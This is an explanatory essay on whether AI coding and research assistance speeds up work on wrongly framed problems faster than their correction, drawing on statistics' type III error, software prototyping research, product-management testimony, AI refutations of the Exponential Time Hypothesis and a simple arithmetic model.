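# Does AI assistance speed up work on wrongly framed problems more than it speeds up their correction?

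## What a wrongly framed problem is

Problem framing is the choice of what problem to solve, what will count as success and which assumptions to take as given. People make this choice before most of the visible work begins, often without noticing, and they can get it wrong. The work that follows may then be excellent and still not deliver what anyone needed. Statisticians, planners and software engineers have each described this kind of failure, mostly under different names. AI systems that write code and run experiments make it matter more in practice, because they let people produce work much faster whether or not the framing is right.

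Suppose a company sells appointment software to clinics, and several receptionists ask for a way to export the week's appointments to a spreadsheet. The developers build an export that is fast and passes every automated test, but a month later almost nobody uses it. The receptionists had wanted to find and phone patients who missed an appointment, and had assumed that a spreadsheet was the only way to get a list of them. The developers made a framing error, a mistake in the choice of problem, so even a perfect export could not have given the clinics what they needed. If the receptionists had needed a spreadsheet and the export had dropped every tenth appointment, that would have been an execution error, a mistake in carrying out a task whose goal is right.

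Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the work meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people need. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm with the usual short version, from 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) explains why validation is harder. A specification describes one proposed solution, which may not achieve its goal. Validation requires judgement because it compares a description with actual needs, whereas verification compares two descriptions and leaves no room for disagreement if the specification is precise enough.

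Their example is a rule that every significant term in a requirements document must appear in its glossary. A program can easily check that each underlined term has an entry, but in 2008, at least, a person had to decide which terms were significant enough to underline. All the tests in the clinic story were the kind a program can easily do, and the developers could have written ten times as many without learning anything about missed appointments.

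### The error of the third kind

In statistics, a type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis (usually the claim that there is no effect) when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third kind, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball took most of his examples from his own experience at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

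In one of them an engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician nineteen particle diameters, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method could not measure anything smaller. He wanted the mean and variance of the whole distribution, which he assumed to be normal. The statistician was busy and handed him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, a sensible tool for a sample that lacks its smallest values. But the nineteen numbers were not a sample. The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage of them exceeded each diameter, and the diameters themselves followed from the times at which he took his readings. The random quantities were the percentages, which were not on the list. (From 1.6 downwards the diameters fall in even steps of 0.1, which ought to have given the game away.)

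The mistake came to light when the engineer, working through the reprint, got a value far outside the range of a table he needed. He checked his arithmetic, found no errors, and reluctantly went back to the statistician.

Another of Kimball's researchers telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlation coefficients were equal. The friend gave him the standard test for independent coefficients, but his were not independent because they had a variable in common. The test apparently gave no sign of trouble, and the error came to light only because both men later attended the same seminar, where the researcher thanked his friend for the advice. A faster calculator would not have helped this researcher, though it would have brought the engineer back sooner.

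Kimball also saw a problem with his own evidence, since people hear about errors of this kind only when somebody corrects them. He supposed that for each corrected error there were many more that nobody corrected. The same caution applies to programmers' stories about their abandoned projects.

Management researchers also took up the idea. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper from 1972, proposed a form of structured argument to minimise such errors. In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) defined the error as a probability, the chance that somebody has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. This probability is much harder to estimate than the probabilities of the first two kinds of error. A statistician can calculate the risk of a type I error from the null hypothesis and the test, but calculating the risk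 of having solved the wrong problem would require knowing how likely each rival problem was to be the right one. Data collected for one of those problems usually contain little information about that.

In statistics, the label never became standard, probably for two reasons. First, people kept using it for other errors. Frederick Mosteller had already applied it in 1948 to rejecting a null hypothesis for the wrong reason, and Henry Kaiser later applied it to getting the direction of an effect wrong. *An Alternative Approach to Analyze Ipsative Data. Revisiting Experiential Learning Theory* lists these meanings alongside Kimball's. Second, many statisticians regard choosing the question as someone else's job. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, calls that choice "an extra-statistical matter" in a 2026 article in the magazine *Significance*, and observes that teachers concentrate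 on techniques and assume someone has already settled the question.

In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), Hand accused much of the profession of errors of the third kind, and his later article gives an example in which a whole field made one. Medical researchers who wanted to know whether a new measuring method agreed with an old one routinely computed the correlation between the two. But an instrument that always reads double correlates perfectly with a correct one, even though their readings differ. Doing thousands of these calculations correctly did not by itself alert anyone to the mistake.

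Davidov (2026), in *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference*, uses "type III error" in a narrower, technical sense, but his version shows with unusual clarity how extra effort can make a wrong framing worse. Take three groups of equal size with true means θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. A researcher assumes that the means can only stay level or rise, and so tests

H₀: θ₁ = θ₂ = θ₃ against H₁: θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ θ₃, with at least one strict inequality.

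If the true means are 0, 2 and 1, neither hypothesis is true. Davidov proves that when θ₁ is smaller than both θ₂ and the average of θ₂ and θ₃, the probability that the standard test rejects H₀ approaches 1 as the sample grows. These means meet that condition, because 0 is smaller than both 2 and 1.5. With enough data, the researcher will therefore almost certainly conclude that the means rise steadily, even though the third is lower than the second.

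Davidov proposes an extra test of whether the data are compatible with the assumed ordering. If they are not, and the original test still rejects H₀, Davidov treats the result as a likely type III error and advises the researcher to revisit the assumptions. The extra test can detect this framing error automatically because the researcher wrote the doubtful assumption down as an inequality. It would not help if the ordering were right but the doctors needed to know something other than the order of the means.

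### Problems that people understand by trying to solve them

Kimball thought that a consultant who prepared properly and kept asking questions could avoid most errors of the third kind. Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, doubted that this was possible for a large class of problems. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they contrasted "tame" problems, like solving an equation or finding a checkmate, with the "wicked" problems of social policy, which nobody can describe definitively. They argued that what one needs to know about a wicked problem depends on the solution one has in mind. A planner who wants to reduce poverty by raising incomes needs facts about wages, while one who suspects that the schools are at fault needs different facts. A planner may come to suspect the schools only after working on wages for a while, so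 understanding the problem and solving it happen together.

If they are right, people find out what the problem is partly by building, so whatever speeds up building might also speed up the correction of framings. Rittel and Webber would have resisted that conclusion for their own cases, because they held that planners cannot experiment without lasting consequences. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it, and the effects keep unfolding for years, so the solution never conclusively passes its test. A software team can often withdraw a feature in an afternoon, which makes learning by trial far more plausible in software than in city planning.

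Programmers also encounter a small version of the wrongly framed problem, which they call the XY problem. Someone wants X, believes that Y would achieve it, gets stuck on Y, and asks for help with Y alone. The Wooledge wiki, a reference site for users of the Bash command line, collects examples. In one, a user asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper supplies the command, then asks why three, and learns that the user wants the file's extension. The command would have failed on any extension that wasn't three letters long.

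Another user on the same page asks how to get the size of a file and promptly receives a working command. A second helper keeps asking why he needs it. The user has a corrupt 500-megabyte file and a slow connection, so he plans to cut the file into 512-kilobyte pieces and compute a checksum for each. The helper suggests rsync, an existing program that can repair the copy by fetching only the parts that differ. The first answer was correct, but it helped the user continue with an unnecessarily long method.

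Asking why can also go wrong. In a third exchange, a user wants to run a program under the audio group, and a helper wrongly guesses that the user is just trying to get sound working. Some XY problems show up only in unusual cases. Microsoft's *How do I determine whether Explorer is showing or hiding file extensions?* (2024) gives the single function call that answers the question in its title, then points out that Windows never shows some extensions, such as .lnk, and always shows others, such as .dll. A programmer who relied on the call could test it on ordinary documents for a long time before noticing a problem.

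### Three steps of correction

To correct a wrong framing, someone has to build something others can judge, it has to get a real-world response, and someone has to recognise from that response that the goal was wrong, rather than the work. *Throwing away working code* (2009), a post by Eric Ries on the blog Startup Lessons Learned, describes all three in the early history of IMVU, the chat company he co-founded.

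The founders had decided to offer 3D chat as an add-on to existing instant-messaging programs. Ries wrote the code that connected it to every such program he could find, and the company spent many hours polishing and testing it. For only five dollars a day, the company bought a hundred clicks on Google advertisements, but none of the visitors became a paying customer.

The hard part was recognizing the mistake. The founders first made it easier to pay, then made it more obvious that users should pay, then made the program easier to download and start using. Ries admits that they preferred to believe the fault was in the technology or usability. The product also had real execution errors that they could blame instead of the concept. By Ries's own account, it was of low quality and lacked features the founders thought essential. Eventually they measured each stage of use, found that no customers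 were getting past the first few screens, and accepted that a core part of the concept was wrong. Even then, Ries argued for keeping his code, and his co-founders had to overrule him.

Correction time is the time from starting work on a wrong framing to changing it. It consists of building, waiting for outside feedback and recognising what the feedback means, and the share taken by each varies widely. At IMVU, feedback arrived every day, but the founders misread it for some time. Kimball's researcher had his answer at once and then waited for a chance meeting at a seminar.

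AI assistance clearly shortens the time spent building. It includes tools that a person directs, such as a chatbot that writes a function on request, and agents that work alone, such as research agents that plan and run experiments over hours or days with little human help. The two may differ a good deal in how they affect recognition. A person directing a tool sees the intermediate results and can notice an odd one by chance, as the engineer did with his table. When an agent works alone, the agent has to notice the oddity, or a person has to find it afterwards in the record.

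The dispute is over whether AI assistance speeds up work on a wrongly framed problem more than it speeds up the feedback and recognition needed to correct the framing. If the clinic developers finish their export in a day instead of a month, they may find out sooner that the receptionists don't use it and that appointments are still being missed. Or they may spend the time they saved on charts, filters and a mobile version of the export, while the receptionists are as busy as ever and nobody asks them why they still use paper. The outcome depends partly on how much of the correction time was spent building, and partly on what the developers do with the time they save.

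## The case that AI compounds wrong framings

People who think AI makes wrong framings worse usually start from an older, more modest claim, that writing code was never the hard part of software. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987; first published 1986) makes the classic argument for it. The computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essence, which is working out the interlocking concepts a program must embody, and accident, which is getting those concepts into a form a machine can run. Better programming languages and faster machines had already removed much of the accidental difficulty. He thought the remaining hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

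A tool that speeds up only the work of expressing a design in code can make the whole job ten times faster only if that work takes at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted that it did. If expression takes a fraction s of the time and a tool makes it k times faster, the job takes 1 − s + s/k of its original time. With s = 0.3 and k = 10, this is 0.73, so coding ten times faster shortens the schedule by about a quarter. The rest of the work is mostly deciding what to build, and Brooks thought no other part did as much damage when done wrong or was harder to correct later.

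This limits the benefit of faster coding, but it doesn't mean that faster coding does harm. Brooks even recommended quick prototypes, because he thought clients could not correctly specify a modern system before they had tried some versions of it, so his argument partly supports the opposite view. He came closest to saying that faster coding does harm when he wrote that the high cost of altering a building discourages people from changing it on a whim, and that software is much easier to change.

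### The argument in 2026

Marty Cagan, who founded the consultancy Silicon Valley Product Group, thinks that companies can now build so quickly that the real question is what to build. His *AI and the Future of the Product Role* (2026) contrasts two ways of running a software company. Under what he calls the project model, a team receives a list of features and succeeds by shipping them. Someone hopes each feature will solve a problem, but usually nobody has stated the problem. Under the product model, a team receives a problem and a desired outcome, and tests prototypes with users before committing to a solution. Companies are now racing to have AI agents build and release their software, and a project-model company that does so speeds up shipping, which is the one thing it measures. Such a company would have counted the clinics' spreadsheet export as a success on the day it went live.

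David Pereira, who coaches product leaders, says that AI "will amplify misalignment", by which he means disagreement within a company about what it is trying to do. Pendleton (2026), in *Product is already complex. Let's not make it more complex*, records an interview in which he describes a room full of product managers, engineers and designers working frantically, the managers with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He asked which of them was talking to customers. Nobody answered at first, and then they told him that they were working from feedback they had received some time ago. Pereira has also met people, at companies with revenues of tens or hundreds of millions, who have stopped investigating customers' problems because building is now cheaper than finding out. (That isn't obviously foolish. If building is cheaper than asking, it may be the cheapest way to ask, provided somebody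 looks at what happens next.)

*When Shipping Becomes Too Easy*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's company blog, makes the bolder claim that teams risk multiplying their mistakes faster than their good decisions. Suppose a company ships ten features a quarter and two of them solve a real problem. If AI triples its output and nothing else changes, the company ships six useful features and twenty-four useless ones, so both have tripled. Mistakes grow faster than good decisions only if the useful share falls, say to three in thirty. Defending the bolder claim therefore requires reasons why making features easier to build would lead people to choose worse goals or keep bad ones for longer.

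### Four reasons why cheap building might protect a bad goal

Gareth Price, chief technology officer of the AI business intelligence company CorralData, argues in *How Cheap Code Broke Organisational Decision-Making* that the expense of building software used to be "a coordination mechanism". When a half-formed feature would take two weeks of engineering time, somebody questioned it, and the team had to agree on what mattered before starting. A developer who can build the feature in an afternoon doesn't need anyone's agreement. The team still disagrees, but now finds out only after the code is written, when somebody has to decide whether to release it. Price says his company produces more than ever, but much of it never ships because the team never agreed on what it was for.

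Price would be wrong if teams that adopted AI spent no larger a share of their time than before on features without an agreed purpose. Testing this would require counting hours rather than features, since ten abandoned afternoons waste less time than one abandoned two-month project. The answer probably varies with team size. Price concedes that quick prototypes work for small teams with tight feedback loops. Reece (2026), a developer responding to a similar argument, says it mostly concerns large teams and estimates that he is probably shipping twice as fast with half the bugs. A developer working alone doesn't have to agree on a purpose with anyone, but he can still build the wrong thing, and he couldn't detect that by counting bugs.

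Price's remedy is to require a written ticket, with acceptance criteria, before any AI-assisted coding begins. *The Faster You Go, the Wronger You Get*, a newsletter essay, gives a reason for caution about this remedy. AI models do better work from precise instructions, so teams write more detailed plans. Because the plans are detailed, teams believe they have settled questions that only building would have raised, and they can agree very precisely on the wrong goal.

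People also assume that polished work has been thought through. In *AI Made Your Product Team Faster. It Didn’t Make Them Better*, Bastow describes how a product manager turns a vague complaint into a full specification in under an hour. Because it reads as if it were based on research, the company's leaders assume the research was done, and the team goes ahead. Pereira tells of a junior product manager who presented a beautiful, entirely AI-generated strategy to a whole company but could not defend it for two minutes under questioning. It is mildly reassuring that such brief questioning exposed the problem.

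His story about customers is more worrying. He has talked to people who built with AI for three weeks without showing anyone, and when customers saw the result, they commented on its colours. The builders got outside feedback, but it didn't help them judge whether the goal was right. Researchers could fairly easily test whether polish was the cause by showing the same mistaken idea to some customers as a rough sketch and to others as a polished application. If both groups questioned its purpose equally often, polish would not be the cause.

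Another worry is that people find it harder to abandon a goal once they have done a lot of work towards it. Psychologists have studied this as escalating commitment, and Ries's wish to keep his IMVU code is a familiar example. But code that took an afternoon with AI should be easier to throw away than code that took six months, so the worry applies to AI-assisted work only if people grow attached to how much they have produced, regardless of the effort it took.

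Price has the most detailed example. In one week he used AI to build three competing prototypes of a feature, which would once have taken a month. Each would normally have been a small experiment, but he pushed all three well past their original scope and added capabilities nobody had asked for. They ended up solving slightly different versions of the problem, and he found it harder to choose between them than if he had stopped early. This is good evidence that scope grows when building is fast, but weaker evidence about attachment to a wrong goal, since Price doesn't describe clinging to one he had reason to think wrong. Pereira comes closer when he says of the three-week builders that by the end nobody remembered the problem. He now suggests building for between two hours and half a day, then showing customers the result.

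In *When an AI Prototype Turns into a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) reports that he was wrong to predict that an AI-heavy project at his software agency, Lunar, would go very fast at first and then slow sharply as badly structured code piled up. Such a slowdown might make a team reconsider what it is building. Without it, teams may be able to keep extending a mistaken product for longer than he thought.

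The claim about attachment would be wrong if teams dropped AI-built features at least as readily as hand-written ones at the same stage. Atlassian's *The future of product craft* suggests a useful measure, the number of ideas a team ruled out early because a prototype made it obvious that the direction was wrong.

The remaining worry is that reviewers will run short of attention. In *If you thought the speed of writing code was your problem*, Murphy applies the manufacturing principle that speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck only piles up unfinished work at the bottleneck. Developers submit more code to the same number of reviewers, who fall behind and start approving changes they haven't really read. Murphy says he has watched this happen at three companies, and others have since measured the load on reviewers.

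But a code reviewer mostly checks whether code does what its author intended, so a tired one will let through more execution errors than framing errors. Catching framing errors depends more on the attention of the people who watch users, and of the users themselves. A product manager who has five hours a week to watch people try new features can spend an hour on each of five features, or fifteen minutes on each of twenty. Pereira points out that users' capacity to take up new features has not grown, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. If nobody uses a feature, it is probably wrong if the company shipped only that one, but if it shipped twenty, people may not have noticed it.

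Some teams try to stretch this attention with synthetic users, AI systems that play the part of customers. Pereira used them to find out why so few people were responding to his survey, but the response rate did not change. Then, on a morning walk, he saw people commuting and realised that his respondents were probably answering on the move. He tried the survey one-handed on a train, interviewed people to confirm his guess, and changed the survey, which then started working. This worry would be mistaken if people questioned the purpose of each feature as often after output rose as they had before, and synthetic users might one day be good enough to make that happen.

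### Testimony and surveys

Most of this support is testimony, much of it from people with something to sell. Cagan's firm runs workshops on the product model. Pereira coaches product leaders, and he gave his interview to airfocus, which sells software for product managers. Janna Bastow co-founded ProdPad, which also sells such software. They have seen far more teams than most people have, but companies probably call in a coach when something is already going badly.

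The surveys don't measure whether people are working towards the wrong goals. Atlassian's *The AI efficiency paradox* reports that 89% of executives say AI has increased the speed of work, while only 6% are confident they can point to a specific return across their organisation. Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, surveyed 173 executives, according to the methods note in its *How CIOs and CTOs turn AI speed into enterprise value*, so the 6% is about ten people. Wrong goals could explain a missing return, but so could bugs, poor coordination or bad accounting.

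ITPro's *AI is boosting personal productivity but slowing down teams* covers a more relevant result from an Atlassian report, in which 37% of executives said that AI had wasted their teams' time or led them in the wrong direction. That answer combines wasted time with wrong direction, and executives might say the same about other workplace practices, such as meetings.

### Whether people used the slow weeks to think

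Bastow writes that the old friction "created space for thinking". Her argument depends on people having used that space to examine their goals, but writers who agree with her provide much evidence that they often didn't. For example, Murphy watched a team spend six weeks on a feature because a sales representative had paraphrased, in a Slack message, what a prospective customer may have said on a call. The prospect did not buy, and eleven people used the feature, nine of whom were the company's own testers.

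Enterpret's *Key Lessons with Marty Cagan on Building in the AI Era* (2026), a software vendor's recap of a talk, says that about 20% of project-model work achieved its intended outcome before AI. Brodzinski, in *Code Is Not the Outcome, Learning Is*, says that none of the roughly 200 products his agency has helped build performed as intended. These are practitioners' round numbers, but if they are right, building slowly did not ensure good goals.

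LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, reports that developers spend 84% of their time on activities such as planning, documentation, reviewing and communication. If so, faster coding takes away only a small part of their chance to think, but an AI system that writes the plan in a few minutes could take away much more.

Price's argument holds up better against all this than Bastow's. It doesn't require anyone to have reflected while building, only that the expense of building stopped some bad ideas at the start. Those ideas never became products, so they can't be counted as failures. Even if four in five shipped features failed, the share might have been higher without the expense. But expense is a crude filter, because it also stops good ideas that are costly and lets through bad ones that have a powerful sponsor. Measuring how much protection it gave would require following the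 ideas that slow teams turned down and fast teams can now afford to build.

People can also spend the time that AI saves on examining their goals. In an Atlassian survey, workers said AI saved them an average of 1.3 hours a day, which they put mainly into process improvement, strategic thinking and professional development, according to a repost of the ITPro article. This is weak evidence against the pessimistic view, since few people would say in a survey that they had spent the time on features nobody wanted.

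Murphy partly concedes the point. He tells teams that don't know what to build that they have "automated the guessing", but he also says that faster coding makes them question what they are doing sooner. With AI, the six-week feature might have taken three days, so the mistake would have wasted much less time. But he doubts that such teams will benefit. He expects them to hold a meeting, agree that they need to talk to users more, and change nothing.

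## The case that AI exposes wrong framings sooner

The opposing view starts from the point Murphy conceded. A team that spends three days instead of six weeks on a feature nobody wants has more than five weeks left to find out why nobody wants it. On this view, people usually discover that a goal is wrong by building something and seeing what happens, so building faster means discovering the error sooner. Some optimists go further and expect AI systems to find the wrong assumptions themselves. They got a striking example from theoretical computer science in October 2026.

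### Building in order to find out

A prototype is a rough working version that developers build for people to try, often intending to throw it away. The clinic developers could have given a receptionist a crude export after a day's work and sat beside her while she used it. She would probably have scrolled past everything except the missed appointments. A written specification would have helped less, because she already believed she wanted a spreadsheet and would have approved a specification for one.

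*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared seven teams at UCLA that each wrote the same small application, of 2,000 to 4,000 instructions. Four teams began with a specification and three with a prototype. The products performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code with 45% less effort. Their products were easier to learn and use, but somewhat weaker in functionality and robustness. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

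With only three teams on one side, one unusually good team could account for much of the difference. The experiment also provides little evidence about wrong goals. All seven teams had the same product to build, so the results could not have shown whether a prototype would reveal that nobody needed it. The most relevant result is the higher scores for ease of use, which suggest that the teams learned something about a program's future users by trying it out.

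*Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) proposes that specifications and prototypes both work because a team that starts with either one is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it writes the final program. If this is right, AI-built prototypes help only when people still do that thinking. A developer who asks an agent for a prototype, glances at it and then asks for the finished product may never have thought the problem through.

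According to Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), most writers by then agreed that projects need some mixture of specifying and prototyping, but few had much advice on how to combine them. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) did offer a rule. Instead of settling the requirements, then the design, then the code, as in the older "waterfall" model, the team works in cycles. In each cycle it identifies what is most likely to ruin the project and makes whatever would best reduce that risk. If users might not want the product, the team makes a prototype. If two components might not fit together, a detailed specification of how they connect may be more useful.

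Boehm also treated a project's purpose as a hypothesis that software could improve a particular operation. The team keeps testing this hypothesis and ends the project if it fails, for example because someone else has released a better product. So the spiral model gives people a regular chance to question the goal, which many of the companies in Cagan's and Murphy's stories lacked.

Ries later turned his experience at IMVU into the lean-startup method, which treats a company's plans as guesses. The company builds the smallest product that can test a guess, measures what customers do with it, then decides whether to keep the goal or change it. Ries calls this the build-measure-learn loop, and he wants companies to shorten all of it, including the measuring and learning. He also recommends planning the loop backwards, so that founders first decide what they need to learn, then what to measure,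 and only then what to build.

AI makes it tempting to start by building, which can lead to overgrown prototypes like Price's three. A team that had first written down what it wanted to learn would at least have known when to stop.

### The price of changing course

Faster building also changes what a team should do once it has doubts. Even a team that ignores the time and money it has already spent, as is usually advised, still has to spend time building the alternative. Suppose the clinic developers, halfway through the export, come to think there is a 30% chance that the receptionists would rather have an on-screen list of missed appointments. The list is worth ten weeks of the developers' time to the company if the receptionists do prefer it and nothing if they don't, so its expected value is three weeks. The developers should carry on with the export if the list would take six weeks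 to build, but switch to the list if it would take three days.

More generally, a new goal is worth trying when

p × G > C,

where p is the probability that the new goal is right, G is what it is worth if so, and C is the cost of building for it. With G at ten weeks and C at six, the developers would need to be more than 60% sure. If C falls to three working days, 6% is enough. AI assistance therefore lets a team act on a much weaker suspicion, and since evidence about goals is usually weak, this may be the best argument the optimists have. A team can also build for several rival goals at once and compare the results.

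The same inequality applies to continuing with the old goal. If adding another filter for the export takes an afternoon, the developers need very little reason to do it. They can assign a probability to the missed appointments only if somebody has thought of them. Faster coding doesn't help a team whose members all believe in the spreadsheet, unless they watch someone use it. Other work involved in changing course, such as retraining staff at clinics that have come to depend on the old feature, may not get faster either.

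### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

So far the AI system has only built what people asked for. The more ambitious hope is that it could discover a false assumption behind the work, even one a whole field has relied on for decades.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. There are 2^n settings, so ten switches give 1,024 and each further switch doubles the number. Researchers had found methods much faster than trying every setting, but the time these methods needed still grew exponentially.

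In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn). A stronger version, SETH, covers rules that name more than three switches. It implies that as the rules get longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying every setting.

Nobody had proved either claim, but both were very useful. A researcher would show that a fast algorithm for some other problem could be turned into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. If ETH was true, the other problem had no fast algorithm either. One such problem is to find k people in a group of n who all know one another. Checking every set of k people takes roughly n^k steps, and under ETH no algorithm can do substantially better as k grows. Researchers who accepted ETH therefore had a good reason to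 stop looking for a faster algorithm, and so ETH became part of how they framed their problems.

An exact count of the results that assumed ETH is hard to find. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 refers loosely to hundreds of papers in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布* (2026). *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites twenty works, but only as examples of what ETH and SETH had supported.

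The evidence for ETH was thinner than its wide use might suggest. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a note he had drafted about two years earlier on why he believed ETH and two similar conjectures. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and that it was his opinion. For the conjecture that P does not equal NP, he could add that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in the enormous class NP. He wished he had a similar argument for ETH and doubted that anyone would find one.

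On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the model's algorithm takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a factor that matters much less. As n grows, that exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c, however small. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, because SETH implies ETH. By the next day Anthropic had posted its own refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

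Confirmation came quickly. Both companies had put their results into Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead an outside effort to understand and verify its result before publication, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow was calling the hypothesis "toast". Because Lean can also confirm a proof of the wrong statement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked that the statement OpenAI had verified correctly expressed the intended result. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

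Researchers then began revising work that had depended on ETH. Pasin Manurangsi's 2017 paper had "ETH-hardness" in its title. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a new version, dated 27 October 2026, in which the phrase is "Almost-ETH-hardness". Gasarch and two colleagues had just published a book on results of this kind, and Fortnow called it "badly timed".

Other assumptions were refuted in the same few weeks. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A straightforward method takes about n² steps, and researchers widely believed that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 2. Anthropic obtained one that takes about n^1.9992 steps. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another widely used assumption and a recently proposed conjecture about arithmetic progressions. ETH had lasted 27 years, but if new assumptions now last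 only months, people will have much less time to build on them.

The damage was also milder than in the clinic. A paper showing that a problem is hard if ETH is true remains correct, and Fortnow points out that the problem may still be hard even though ETH is false. The new algorithm doesn't help with practical problems either. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's best version tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The main practical change is that researchers again have reason to look for faster algorithms for many problems whose apparent difficulty rested on the Hyperclique Hypothesis.

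Some of them have replaced the old assumptions with new ones. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter (2026) uses a different unproved assumption to recover several bounds that once relied on ETH. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that 3SUM has no algorithm faster than about n^1.5, at least until AI gives a slightly faster one. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* stresses the value of bounds that need no unproved assumption, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove them for general models of computation. Replacing a refuted conjecture with a weaker one is sensible, but the weaker one may also be refuted.

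### Why ETH was an easier target than most framings

ETH had a name and an exact mathematical statement, and everyone in the field knew it was unproven, so a person could ask an AI system whether it was true. The clinic developers never wrote down their assumption that receptionists needed a spreadsheet, so nobody would have thought to ask a model to refute it. ETH is closer to Davidov's ordering of the means, which the researcher had also written down. Whether models question a premise unprompted is a separate issue, which researchers have tested with deliberately flawed questions.

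A proof is also unusually easy to check. Once a model has written one in Lean, a computer can verify it without waiting for customers or patients to do anything. By contrast, if an AI system had told the clinic developers that their export was a mistake, they could have settled the matter only by asking a receptionist. The suggestion could still have been valuable, because a single well-chosen question to her might have saved them the month's work.

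The successes also need setting against the attempts that failed. Early in October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, among them a proof of the unique games conjecture, another assumption on which researchers had based hardness results. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems people gave it. So when a model fails to refute an assumption, this is only weak evidence that the assumption is true. (Gasarch's human colleagues had failed to refute ETH for decades.)

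Anthropic describes another project in which Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function. Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model, which tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran a total of 2,400 commands. These sessions produced a new lower bound, but not a proof of the hypothesis.

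This is good evidence that an AI system can try and discard approaches with little effort. Few people could work through 650 failed ideas without growing attached to some of them. But all 650 were ways to reach a goal Sumner had chosen, so Claude could drop them without questioning the goal.

In *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post, Favaro and Clark emphasise how few directional decisions humans still make. The number of decisions doesn't show how much each one matters, so optimists could be wrong to take it as a sign that AI systems will soon reconsider goals as readily as they now discard methods. Anthropic describes only two decisions by Sumner, to work on the Riemann hypothesis and to try again, while Claude made a great many. If the hypothesis had been the wrong problem, Claude could have made all its own decisions well without anybody discovering the mistake.

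## A worked model of where the two views part

Both sides agree that AI speeds up building. Optimists tend to count the weeks until a team corrects its goal, while pessimists tend to count the work the team has built on the wrong goal by then. Simple arithmetic shows that AI can reduce the number of weeks while increasing the amount of work built on the wrong goal.

Let B be the weeks a team spends building before anyone outside can respond, F the weeks it waits for feedback, and R the weeks it takes to recognise that the goal was wrong. If AI makes these steps s, f and r times faster, the correction time is

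T = B/s + F/f + R/r.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the clinic developers plan a larger export that takes eight weeks to build. They need four weeks of use to learn anything, then spend another four blaming the download button before somebody asks about missed appointments. They keep adding to the export throughout. One unit of output is what they produce in a week without AI, so without AI they build 16 units before correcting the goal after 16 weeks.

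Suppose AI makes building four times faster and changes nothing else, so s = 4 and f = r = 1. Then T = 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weeks. But the developers now produce four units a week, so by then they have built 40 units on the assumption that receptionists need a spreadsheet. The amplification ratio is the output built on the wrong framing with AI divided by the output built on it without AI, here 40/16 = 2.5. It also equals the speed-up in building divided by the speed-up in correction, 4/1.6, so a ratio above 1 means that AI has sped up work on the wrong problem more than its correction.

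The extra output all comes from the last two steps. If work continues throughout, output is

s × T = B + s × (F/f + R/r).

The developers build eight units of work on the wrong goal in the first version, whatever their speed. During the eight weeks of waiting and arguing, they build another eight units without AI or 32 with it. If they worked on something else during those weeks, they would build only the first eight units on the wrong goal, with or without AI, and would still correct the goal six weeks sooner with AI.

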